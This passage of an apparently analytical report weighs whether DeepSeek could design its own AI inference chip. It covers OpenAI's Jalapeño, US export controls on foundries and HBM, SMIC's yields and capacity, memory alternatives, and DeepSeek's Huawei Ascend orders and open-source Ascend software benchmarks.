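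Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that Jalapeño runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Broadcom sells the chip, so this is the optimistic case. If he is right, OpenAI would recover a $500 million design cost after replacing $1 billion worth of GPUs. Some of that saving comes from Broadcom's profit margin being lower than Nvidia's. DeepSeek would save this way only if Huawei's margin on its cards is larger than a design partner's.

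OpenAI has the volume to make the project pay. Its next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. A pair of racks with 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips, not counting the power used for cooling. That is more than the number required in the example at r = 1. OpenAI is also developing a second generation, which can reuse much of the work on the first.

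The chip had not reached that scale by autumn 2026. Tan said in early September that Broadcom had started shipping it, but a week earlier Shan and colleagues had reported that OpenAI had only engineering samples. Both accounts can be right if the first shipments were small. OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and it will keep buying from Nvidia and AMD. It intends Jalapeño for its own use, although Roach's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026) reports that the company has not ruled out a wider release.

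A custom chip can also lower the price a company pays for the chips it still buys. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points out that OpenAI can use its chip as leverage in negotiations with Nvidia. A 5% discount on 20 billion yuan of hardware would save DeepSeek about $150 million a year, a considerable part of the cost of designing a chip. But Huawei has little reason to offer a discount while it has more orders than it can fill.

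### T-Head and its cloud business

Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, is the closest Chinese precedent. According to Huxiu, Alibaba formed it in 2018 by combining C-Sky, a chip company with more than ten years of designs, with architects from Alibaba's own research academy. T-Head started with nearly 300 people, including circuit designers and verification engineers. A team of that size would be a very large addition to a company as small as DeepSeek.

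TSMC made T-Head's chips, and Alibaba Cloud took almost all of the early output. Huxiu says T-Head still took nearly eight years from the start of the project to volume shipments. It concludes that DeepSeek, with no earlier chip to learn from and no cloud business, will have a harder time.

The eight years are a poor guide to how long a design takes. T-Head announced its first inference chip, the Hanguang 800, in 2019, only a year after its founding. Its next major product, the Yitian 710 of 2021, was a general-purpose server processor, so Huxiu is wrong to treat these chips as successive generations of one line. The Zhenwu accelerator followed in 2023. For much of this time, demand for running large language models was also far lower than what DeepSeek has now.

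T-Head's history is more useful as evidence about customers. Alibaba Cloud could rent the chips to thousands of businesses and use them for many kinds of work, so T-Head could keep producing while it improved the design and software. In the formula, a cloud business raises the number of chips a company can use without persuading anyone else to buy them. DeepSeek has only its own model service to start with. It could sell chips to others, but it would need salespeople, technical support and spare parts, which F does not include.

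### When models change faster than chips

DeepSeek twice changed how its models store and read the cache in 2026, which is an argument against building a chip around its current models. If a chip takes three years to reach volume production, DeepSeek would probably make several such changes before it had installed most of the units.

A mismatch between chip and model lowers r. Suppose a chip matches the alternative's speed for the first half of its life, then has to run a new model at only 0.6 times the alternative's speed. Its r averages 0.8 over its life, which raises the break-even in the example from 57,000 chips to 100,000.

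How likely this is depends on how much the designers build into fixed circuits. TechSpot describes Jalapeño as less flexible than a GPU, but Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip, and the evidence favours them. Within two months, OpenAI achieved high performance on the chip with three open models it had not planned to run. It had no code for DeepSeek's latent attention until it began testing R1, and its AI coding system, Codex, wrote the necessary kernels. The engineers also got the video game *Doom* to run on the chip.

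This flexibility requires more work, since OpenAI says each new family of models still needs new kernels. AI reduces that work. For some parts of GPT-OSS, kernels written by OpenAI's models ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. A designer that can count on such help has less reason to build a particular attention method into the hardware, and can limit the fixed parts to things that change slowly, such as number formats and the memory system.

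DeepSeek also controls the design of both its models and its chip. It can tell its chip designers what the next model will need, and it can choose the next model's dimensions to suit a chip already in production, as it did when it designed V3 around the H800's slow links. But fitting a new model to an older chip could mean giving up an improvement like V4.1-Flash's smaller cache, which would probably cost more than the chip saved.

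TechInsights gives another reason an older chip might keep its value. Businesses build products around a particular model and want it to stay available, so the hardware that runs it also stays useful for longer. This suits OpenAI, which sells many models at different prices. DeepSeek would benefit only if enough of its customers stayed on older models instead of switching to cheaper new ones.

Huxiu sees a larger market among companies that run DeepSeek's open models on their own servers. They could buy a chip designed for those models, and each sale would help cover the fixed cost. But releasing the models openly also helps DeepSeek's competitors. Huxiu counts 15 Chinese chip companies that adapted their products to V3.1's number format within weeks of the model's release. Any of them can download the next model too and tune a chip to it, and DeepSeek could then buy that chip without paying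 to design one.

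## Where the chip could be made and where its memory would come from

DeepSeek needs a foundry to make its chip and a supply of fast memory to put beside it. US export rules restrict its access to the leading foreign suppliers of both. In China, only one foundry makes the kind of chip it needs in volume, and that foundry has more orders than it can fill.

### The foundry rule

US export law applies to advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung, though neither company is American, because both use American tools, software and technology to make them. Until 2025, foundries relied largely on their customers' descriptions of what a chip could do. BIS concluded that customers could misstate a chip's performance, or order a chip just small enough to avoid suspicion and have another company combine several into a more powerful product.

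BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that a logic chip is a restricted data-centre AI chip if the foundry makes it on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or gives it non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in all advanced chips. The foundry needs a licence to ship such a chip unless one of these conditions holds:

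- The designer is "approved", meaning that the US government has vetted it, or "authorised", which mainly covers companies from Taiwan and allied countries whose orders the foundry reports to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list gives the same attestation.

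For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS estimates the count by multiplying each chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the chips in the package. At 100 million per square millimetre, roughly what a 7-nanometre process allows, 30 billion transistors take up 300 square millimetres, a third to half the size of a large AI chip.

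A company headquartered in China cannot become an approved designer, because BIS thinks such a company could come under pressure to give foundries false information. When Reuters reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek had talked to foundries, DeepSeek could still have ordered a small chip from TSMC or Samsung without a licence, as long as the chip's performance stayed below the limits for finished accelerators.

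BIS closed that route in November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that also restricts rented computing power, gives designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to the South Korean newspaper ETNews, attestations from foundries and packaging companies no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China. ETNews says the rule targets Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split up their designs to stay below the transistor limit. A DeepSeek subsidiary abroad would not help, because the location of the parent's headquarters also counts, as Morrison Foerster confirms.

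DeepSeek would now need a licence to have even a small chip made on an advanced foreign process. An earlier change, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026, but Chinese companies are not eligible. A chip from an approved foreign designer would still need a licence if it exceeded the performance limits, because it would be going to China.

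DeepSeek could still use an older process. The presumption does not cover a 28-nanometre chip with flat transistors, but such a chip fits only about a sixth as many transistors into the same area as a 7-nanometre one. It would have too few arithmetic units for DeepSeek's latent attention, which uses them heavily.

### The HBM rule

BIS (2024) added HBM to its control list on 2 December 2024. The rule applies to HBM whose "memory bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A typical stack covers about 110 square millimetres, so it is controlled if its bandwidth exceeds about 220 gigabytes per second. HBM4 stacks, the newest generation, deliver about 2,000 gigabytes per second or more.

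SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, but Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the rule also covers stacks made outside the United States, through the same principle that BIS applies to foreign foundries. Under *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, BIS allows exports without a licence only by companies from the United States and certain allied countries, and only for stacks with a density below 3.3, or less than 363 gigabytes per second for the same typical stack. The November 2026 rule left the HBM control in place.

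DeepSeek would have to find a foundry in China, but someone could have bought the memory before the ban and stored it. However, one of Reuters' sources dates the chip project to mid-2025, more than six months after the HBM rule took effect, so DeepSeek had no obvious reason to stockpile memory before the ban.

### How SMIC makes small features

SMIC is China's largest foundry and the only one in the country with a 7-nanometre-class process, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). The term "7-nanometre" names a generation of chip technology, not a measurement. The closest wires on such a chip are about 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre.

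Foundries print these patterns by shining light through a mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive layer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. TSMC's newest processes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, but they cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in one exposure.

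SMIC can still make finer lines by using several steps for each layer, a method called multiple patterning. One common version works like this:

1. The machine prints temporary lines 80 nanometres apart.
2. Another tool coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line.
3. A chemical removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain for each one, now 40 nanometres apart.
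4. The walls serve as a mask for etching the wafer, and further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Doing this twice gives four lines for each original one. Engineers can also split a pattern across several masks and print the parts one after another, but each exposure must then line up with the last to within a few nanometres.

Every additional step takes machine time and can ruin chips through dust, uneven etching or poor alignment. In a hypothetical process with 50 extra steps, each spoiling 1% of the chips, only about 60% would survive. Washington has also tried to stop SMIC from getting more out of its machines. BIS's January 2025 rule restricts equipment, software and technology that improve a DUV machine's alignment or let it print smaller features.

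SMIC has taken the method furthest with its newest process, N+3. A teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei smartphone processor made on N+3, found denser circuits than before but much lower efficiency than foreign chips. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, still places the process in the 7-nanometre class. TechInsights (2026), in *Can China even build data center AI chips?*, accepts that SMIC can make a production-quality phone chip this way, but expects yields to be too low for data-centre AI chips, which are much larger.

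The effect of size follows from a simple model of yield. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip, the share of working chips is

Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. At 0.245 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 120 square millimetres has a yield of 75%, but an AI chip of 600 square millimetres has a yield of only 23%. SMIC could therefore be quite successful with phones and still struggle with accelerators. TechInsights' objection is also specific to N+3, and a designer could choose one of SMIC's older 7-nanometre processes, which are less dense but have had longer to mature.

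Chinese lithography machines do not yet remove the limit. Ma Jingjing (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment displayed a model of its next machine in November. The machine is "dry", meaning it lacks the water that lets the best DUV equipment print finer lines. It could print the coarser layers of an advanced chip, but probably not the hardest ones.

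### What Goldman Sachs expects

In August 2026 Goldman Sachs estimated that China's production of advanced wafers (7 nanometres and below) fell 92% short of the country's needs in 2025, and forecast that the shortfall would narrow to 34% by 2035, according to Caixin Global's *China's advanced chip supply to surge 46% annually through 2035, Goldman says* (2026).

Financial News (2026) reports that Goldman expects demand for 619,000 wafers a month in 2035 and a supply of 410,000, with supply growing by 46% a year and demand by 17%. Those rates imply a supply of about 9,300 wafers a month in 2025 and demand of about 129,000, which fits the 92% shortfall. Most of the new supply depends on SMIC, which Goldman expects to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of advanced capacity each year from 2026 to 2031.

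The source for Goldman's yield assumptions is less direct. *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026), a blogger's article republished by Huxiu, says the bank assumes that SMIC's yield on advanced processes is 23% in 2026 and will reach 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. The article puts TSMC's yield at 7 nanometres above 90%. SMIC does not publish its yields, so Goldman's figures are forecast inputs rather than measurements.

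The *Financial Times* had reported a higher figure in February 2025, when it said Huawei had raised the yield of its Ascend chips to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. The two figures need not conflict, because Goldman's covers all of SMIC's advanced production, including the newer and harder N+3 process, and companies count yield differently. A chip with a defect can still count as good if the designer disables the faulty core and sells the rest of the chip, as OpenAI planned for with Jalapeño.

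### How many wafers a large order takes

If DeepSeek wanted 160,000 accelerators, the number it reportedly plans to deploy from Huawei, and each contained two processor chips of 600 square millimetres, it would need 320,000 working chips. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 90 chips of that size, excluding the incomplete ones around the edge.

| Yield | Where the figure comes from | Good chips per wafer | Wafers needed |
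|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Goldman's assumption for 2026 | 21 | 15,000 |
| 40% | *Financial Times* report on Ascend, 2025 | 36 | 9,000 |
| 50% | Goldman's assumption for 2030 | 45 | 7,000 |
| 75% | Goldman's assumption for 2035 | 68 | 5,000 |
| 90% | TSMC at 7 nanometres | 81 | 4,000 |

At SMIC's assumed yield, DeepSeek would need nearly four times as many wafers as at TSMC's. The share of China's capacity this would take depends on how Goldman defines supply. If Goldman counts whole wafers, the 15,000 DeepSeek would need equal about seven weeks of the country's entire 2025 output. If Goldman has already subtracted the chips that fail, the foundries were processing perhaps 40,000 wafers a month, and the order would take about 11 days. Even so, DeepSeek would need a considerable share of a line that many other companies also want to use.

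Low yield is a much smaller problem for the chip's cost than for its wafer supply. If a processed wafer cost $15,000, a good chip would cost about $710 at 23% yield and $185 at 90%. With two chips per accelerator, the difference is about $1,050. In the earlier break-even example, where each chip saved $7,000, DeepSeek could absorb that and still save money, but it would have more trouble finding another 11,000 wafers.

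DeepSeek would need fewer wafers if it used smaller chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether Chinese companies could use smaller chips and advanced packaging to offset their weaker processes. In the simple yield model, halving the chip to 300 square millimetres raises the yield from 23% to 48%. A wafer fits about 197 of the smaller chips, and about 94 of them would work. Those 94 have the same total area as 47 large chips, more than twice the number of working large chips a wafer would produce. But the designer would have to join four chips in each accelerator instead of two. The connections between them take up area and use power, and a packaging fault could waste four good chips.

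### Getting a place at SMIC

SMIC has little spare capacity overall. James reports that it ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. That figure covers the whole company, which mostly uses older processes, so it is weak evidence of how full the advanced line is. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate obstacle for Chinese AI chips than chip design.

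Money alone will probably not get DeepSeek to the front of the queue. Huxiu quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, as saying that the company first honours the commitments it and its customers have already made to each other, so a latecomer who offers a higher price does not automatically get capacity. The policy makes sense for a foundry because regular customers keep its factories busy when demand falls. Huxiu also reports, without naming them, that some designers with good products have had their tape-outs postponed from the first quarter to the second and then indefinitely.

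Zhao's remarks are weaker evidence about AI chips than Huxiu suggests. The same article quotes SMIC saying it does not make GPUs or other main AI processors, only supporting chips such as those that manage power. This seems to conflict with the article's claim that SMIC has the only Chinese line producing advanced AI chips at scale. SMIC has good reason to say little about its customers for advanced chips because it is under US sanctions. Zhao was therefore describing a general policy, which may or may not decide who gets 7-nanometre wafers. Government priorities could matter more, and they might favour DeepSeek as a national success or Huawei as the established supplier.

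DeepSeek's timing is also poor. According to Ma Jingjing, Zhao said in November 2026 that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until the middle or second half of 2028. Memory supply might then meet demand, but computing chips could remain scarce. Even if DeepSeek worked as fast as OpenAI, a design begun in January 2027 would reach tape-out in the middle of the shortage.

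A tape-out and a few test wafers would be much easier to arrange than volume production because they take little capacity. DeepSeek could therefore have a working chip well before it could make enough of them to equip a data centre. To reach volume production sooner, it could hire a design partner that already has an allocation at SMIC, or persuade Huawei to share its own. Either way, the wafers would probably be ones that would otherwise have gone to another Chinese accelerator. DeepSeek would have more computing power, but China's total would rise only if the new chip did more work per wafer than the one it displaced.

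### Where Chinese HBM could come from

HBM is difficult to make, even for a company that already produces good ordinary memory. The manufacturer has to thin each memory chip, make thousands of vertical connections through it, and stack eight or more chips precisely. One faulty layer can spoil the stack, so if each layer succeeds 95% of the time, a stack of eight works 66% of the time and a stack of twelve 54%.

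Huawei has gone furthest among Chinese accelerator designers in developing its own HBM. In September 2025 it announced two kinds, HiBL 1.0 for the Ascend 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. Their announced performance is useful but well behind the best foreign memory. All the memory in a 950PR together delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, less than a single HBM4 stack. Huawei did not disclose how much of its own HBM it can get, and it would have little reason to sell any to a customer building a rival to Ascend unless the two companies agreed to share the result.

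Stockpiled memory is a temporary source. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had bought about 13 million HBM stacks, mainly from Samsung, before the ban took effect. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of its 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each. Huawei has been using the stacks since, so the estimate doesn't reliably show how many remain in late 2026. A company planning to receive most of its chips in 2029 could not rely on them.

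That leaves CXMT, China's main producer of DRAM, the type of memory chip inside an HBM stack. The trade press reported in 2025 that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3, which foreign companies had introduced in 2022. Ma Tong (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that on 20 September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM platform, along with two new 24-gigabit chips of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory for phones and laptops. The announcement is evidence that CXMT can make denser memory chips, which HBM also needs, but not that it can stack them in large quantities.

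American rules also restrict this step. Factories that make advanced DRAM cannot receive restricted equipment or help from American staff, and in January 2025 BIS widened its definition of advanced DRAM. The definition now covers chips that store more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, down from 0.288, and chips with more than 3,000 vertical connections, a feature typical of HBM. CXMT can keep using the machines it has, but will find it harder to buy and maintain foreign ones for HBM.

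### Designing around HBM

DeepSeek could avoid the HBM shortage by using LPDDR5X, an ordinary low-power memory. A 64-bit package delivers about 68 gigabytes per second at the standard speed of 8.5 gigabits per second per connection. Sixteen packages around one processor would provide 1.1 terabytes per second. If each package contained four of CXMT's 24-gigabit chips, the sixteen would hold 192 gigabytes, a third more than the 950DT.

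The drawback is that this design would take 34 milliseconds to read the parameters for one V3 token, compared with 9.3 for the 950DT in the earlier best-case calculation. DeepSeek's newer models make the design more attractive. V4.1-Flash uses only 16 billion parameters per token, so at one byte each, reading them would take about 15 milliseconds, which allows nearly 70 tokens per second for a single user. That would be adequate for a chat service but slow for agents that write long chains of reasoning. The processor would also need many more memory connections, which take up space along its edges.

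A design that kept the whole model in SRAM would be much faster, but would need a very large area of silicon. In TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the smallest SRAM cell stores one bit and takes up 0.027 square micrometres. A 600-square-millimetre chip containing only these cells would hold about 2.8 gigabytes, so storing the 800 gigabytes of V4-Pro would take nearly 290 chips. Real chips also need space for arithmetic units, wiring and control circuits, so the number would be far higher. The design would avoid the memory that DeepSeek cannot easily buy, but it would need many advanced wafers, which are also hard for DeepSeek to get. SRAM does tolerate defects better than other circuits, though, because designers can add spare rows.

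DeepSeek could also bond ordinary DRAM directly on top of the processor, a design its engineers asked hardware makers for in 2025. The connections can be very short and numerous, so the memory itself does not have to be fast. But the memory sits on the hottest part of the package, its area limits its capacity, and the manufacturer has to bond two chips without ruining either. According to Ma Tong, such three-dimensional designs were a main topic at an AI computing conference in Beijing in September 2026.

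The LPDDR5X design is the easiest of these for Chinese factories to make, because CXMT already mass-produces the memory. It would suit a cheap chip for serving many users who can accept slower answers, and DeepSeek could reserve its Huawei and Nvidia hardware for customers who need faster ones.

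## DeepSeek's Huawei orders and software, August to December 2026

After the Reuters report, DeepSeek prepared to buy far more Huawei chips than Liang had described to investors in May. Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. According to TechNode's (2026) summary of the report, the chips are for inference, and DeepSeek had no plans then to train models on them. A November report that DeepSeek would train its next large model on the Ascend 950 suggests that the plan changed or that the training chips will come from a separate order.

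The planned purchase of 160,000 cards is ten times the 16,000 mentioned in the leaked transcript of Liang's May meeting. Huawei could spare roughly 16,000 for DeepSeek at the time, and Huxiu notes that Liang said more than 100,000 were going to China's big internet companies. The planned purchase would make DeepSeek one of Huawei's largest customers. No report makes clear whether the 160,000 cards include the earlier 16,000.

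### The Ulanqab site and Huawei's output

The data centre is in Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres from Beijing with plenty of electricity and a cool climate. DeepSeek advertised senior jobs there in April, at up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Bloomberg later put the site's planned power at about one gigawatt. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that part of the site could open in late 2027 or early 2028, but that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

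A gigawatt divided among 160,000 cards is about 6 kilowatts per card, several times what a card and its share of the servers and cooling should need. This fits Bloomberg's description of the order as only part of the site's eventual capacity. For comparison, Epoch AI assumes that one large building at Huawei's campus in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, can hold 100,000 950DTs.

Huawei may need more than a year to deliver the chips. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), another summary of the Bloomberg report, says shortages of high-end memory and other parts limit production of the 950DT to several hundred thousand in 2026. DeepSeek wants more than half of that output if the total is 300,000, or about a quarter if it is 600,000. Huawei also has other customers to supply and wants to export a few. Its reported target of 750,000 chips for 2026, cited in domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts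 Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*, covers the whole 950 series, including the 950PR.

A delivery time of a year or more would suit Ulanqab, which will not open before late 2027. The wait would be a bigger problem if DeepSeek needed the cards sooner and had space for them elsewhere.

Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, so two cards with the same name can perform differently. This lets Huawei sell more of what it makes, but the computing power DeepSeek gets from 160,000 cards will depend partly on their grades.

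### The components released on 30 September

To use that many Ascend cards, DeepSeek had to rewrite much of the software it had developed for Nvidia GPUs. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of six components as open source.

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| TileLang | A programming language for writing kernels |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices |
| TileKernels | Handles simpler calculations on lists of numbers and moves data in memory |
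| FlashMLA | Runs sparse attention on long texts |
| DeepSelect | Selects items from large sets of data |
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to experts on other cards and combines the results |

Only the Ascend versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP were new projects, according to Huxiu. The other four already existed, and DeepSeek added support for Huawei's chips to them.

TileLang matters most for moving code between chips. A programmer describes a calculation in fairly general terms, and the compiler adapts it to the chip. For Ascend chips, it produces code in Ascend C, Huawei's lower-level language. DeepSeek said in a September statement that it uses TileLang for most of the kernels that train V4, and that every TileLang kernel in its training now has a fast Ascend version.

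DeepSeek did not invent TileLang, although Liang called the language self-developed in the leaked transcript. Huxiu counts 11 core authors on the TileLang paper of April 2025, with six from Peking University, four from Microsoft Research Asia and one from Imperial College London. DeepSeek contributed a demanding test of the language and a large collection of working kernels.

The published measurements suggest that the Ascend software is already efficient. In September, FlashMLA reached up to 95% of the 950's theoretical speed when processing prompts and 83% when generating answers, according to 网易智能's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件，联手华为优化128卡超节点* (2026). An update in late November raised these figures to 98.5% and 86.1%, according to 赵's *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (2026). These are DeepSeek's own best results for one part of the model, so a complete service will be less efficient.

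DeepEP's results show what happens as more cards work together. Huxiu took these figures from the project's documentation.

| Cards | Sending tokens to experts | Combining the results |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 375 GB/s | 347 GB/s |
| 128 | 313 GB/s | 272 GB/s |

Sending therefore slows by 17% and combining by 22% when the number of cards rises sixteenfold. Even the lowest bandwidth is well above the 163 gigabytes per second that V4-Pro needs on a chip with the Ascend 950's announced speed, according to the rule in DeepSeek's V4 report. If customers get the same bandwidth, the links should seldom delay the computation.

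That was not yet certain in September. DeepSeek had measured the speeds on a test version of the hardware, with manual settings that Huawei had not released to the public. Huawei planned to publish the firmware needed for full bandwidth in mid-October.

### DeepInfer

On 1 December DeepSeek released the Ascend code for DeepInfer, the software that combines such components into a working service. It schedules requests, manages memory and coordinates the cards. DeepSeek said in its announcement that DeepInfer on Ascend was already handling large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash. Huawei had therefore delivered at least some of its 950DT cards by then, close to the date it had announced a year earlier. DeepSeek did not disclose how many cards it was using or what share of its traffic they handled.

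Other companies can use and modify the code under the Apache 2.0 licence. The code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. But the public version supports only V4.1-Flash and offline inference, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Offline inference means processing a prepared set of prompts, so a company would have to add some of the service itself to answer live users.

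DeepSeek published the following results for V4.1-Flash on the 950DT.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median delay before the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Delay that 90% of requests stayed within | 459 milliseconds |
| Speed of each answer | 137.9 tokens per second |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan (about $17) |

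The median delay was only 277 milliseconds for an input as long as a novel because the cards did not have to process most of it. When a user continues a conversation, or an AI agent takes another step in a task, nearly all of the input is text the model has already processed. DeepSeek stores the KV cache for that text and reloads it. With 97.2% of the input in the cache, the average request contained only about 2,760 new tokens.

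Each card can read 26,030 new tokens per second, according to Ifeng Technology's report of the published data. At that rate, one card would take about 0.1 seconds to read 2,760 tokens and 3.8 seconds to read all 98,440. These times don't predict the actual delay, because DeepSeek divides the work among several cards. But the difference between them means that the 277 milliseconds applies to resuming a long session, and a user who uploads a new document of the same length should expect to wait longer.

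DeepSeek also gives a reading speed of 929,600 tokens per second per card. This includes tokens that the card loaded from the cache instead of processing, which makes the figure almost 36 times as high as it would be without them.

The figures come from a two-hour period, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). They are good evidence that the 950DT can serve long agent sessions quickly, but two hours is too short to show how often the machines fail.

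### What a Huawei card earns

The revenue figure assumes that the cards run at 80% of capacity. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) gives the prices behind it as 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. Despite their lower price, cached tokens bring in 41% of the revenue from input because there are so many of them.

At 117.9 yuan an hour, a card would earn about 1 million yuan ($150,000) in a year, before electricity, buildings and staff. That helps explain why Liang said, according to Huxiu, that he would not mind if Huawei's systems cost 100% or even 200% more than Nvidia's. As long as DeepSeek has customers waiting, it loses far more money when a card arrives a year late than when it pays a high price for one. Securing supply is therefore a stronger reason for DeepSeek to build its own chip than lowering the cost per unit.

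At the same revenue per card, 160,000 cards would earn about $24 billion a year. DeepSeek would need far more demand to reach that total and would probably have to cut its prices to attract it, so the figure for one card can't be used to estimate what the whole order would earn.

DeepSeek compared the 117.9 yuan with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competing product. Zhao infers from the hardware listed in the repository that the product is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. By this measure, one Nvidia GPU earns as much as 2.7 Huawei cards. That is better for Huawei than the four-to-one ratio Liang gave investors, though his comparison was with the newer GB300.

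The performance gap between the two systems in generating answers depends on how many users share a card. In *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a 钛媒体 contributor reads approximate values from graphs in DeepSeek's repository. Both systems used 64 cards and a context of about 130,000 tokens. Each user's speed is a card's output divided by the number of users sharing it.

| Users per card | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend, per user | B200, per user |
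|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 338 | 363 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 39 | 108 |

With eight users, the Ascend produces 93% as much as the B200, but few companies could afford to run either chip for so few users. The article estimates that DeepSeek's live service has about 64 users per card, because its speed of 137.9 tokens per second is close to the 131 that the graph shows for 64 users. With that many users on each chip, the Ascend produces 47% as much as the B200. The gap is wider when the B200 serves more users. With 128, it produces 2.8 times as much as an Ascend with 64 and still answers each user faster.

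In the graphs, going from 64 to 256 users raises the Ascend's output by only 18%, compared with 54% for the B200. The Ascend has half the B200's memory bandwidth, so bandwidth alone can't explain why its output falls to 36% of the B200's at 256 users. It also has less than a fifth of the B200's arithmetic speed, and probably reaches that limit first. A custom DeepSeek chip with much less arithmetic capacity than the 950DT could therefore be a poor choice for V4.1-Flash, even if it had faster memory.

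### Whether DeepSeek still needs its own chip

The Huawei order makes an in-house chip less urgent, since Liang had said he would rather buy chips. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek and Huawei jointly defined the network for the 128-card system. A person close to DeepSeek told Ifeng Technology that working closely with Ascend and other Chinese chips was one of the company's priorities for 2026. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, possibly by 2027.

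DeepSeek may also have influenced Nvidia's chip design without making a chip of its own. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Jensen Huang had visited DeepSeek and that its engineers had suggested changes to the design.

The software could equally help DeepSeek prepare for its own chip. A new accelerator is little use without kernels, and DeepSeek now has a large set written in a language that is not tied to Nvidia. TileKernels already lets a program use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and picks the right version at runtime. In a statement quoted by 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek calls a general high-level language the first step towards an independent software ecosystem for GPUs. It also hopes the Ascend version will serve as an example for other AI chips.

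But the software, though useful preparation for a chip, is weak evidence that one is coming, because DeepSeek would want portable software even if it never built a chip. Huxiu argues that the releases help more Chinese companies produce usable accelerators, which gives DeepSeek more places to buy them. Portability also has limits, since DeepSeek needed separate Ascend projects for matrix multiplication and communication, and it had extensive help from Huawei's engineers. For its own chip, DeepSeek would have to do Huawei's share of that work as well as its own.

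DeepSeek could buy the Huawei cards and still have a use for its own chip. Huawei would deliver most of the 160,000 cards in 2027 or later. If DeepSeek started designing a chip in January 2027 and moved at OpenAI's pace, the chip would arrive in volume in late 2029. Liang expects to write off Huawei cards after three years at most, so DeepSeek would start replacing the Ulanqab cards in about 2030, and its own chip would compete for that order.

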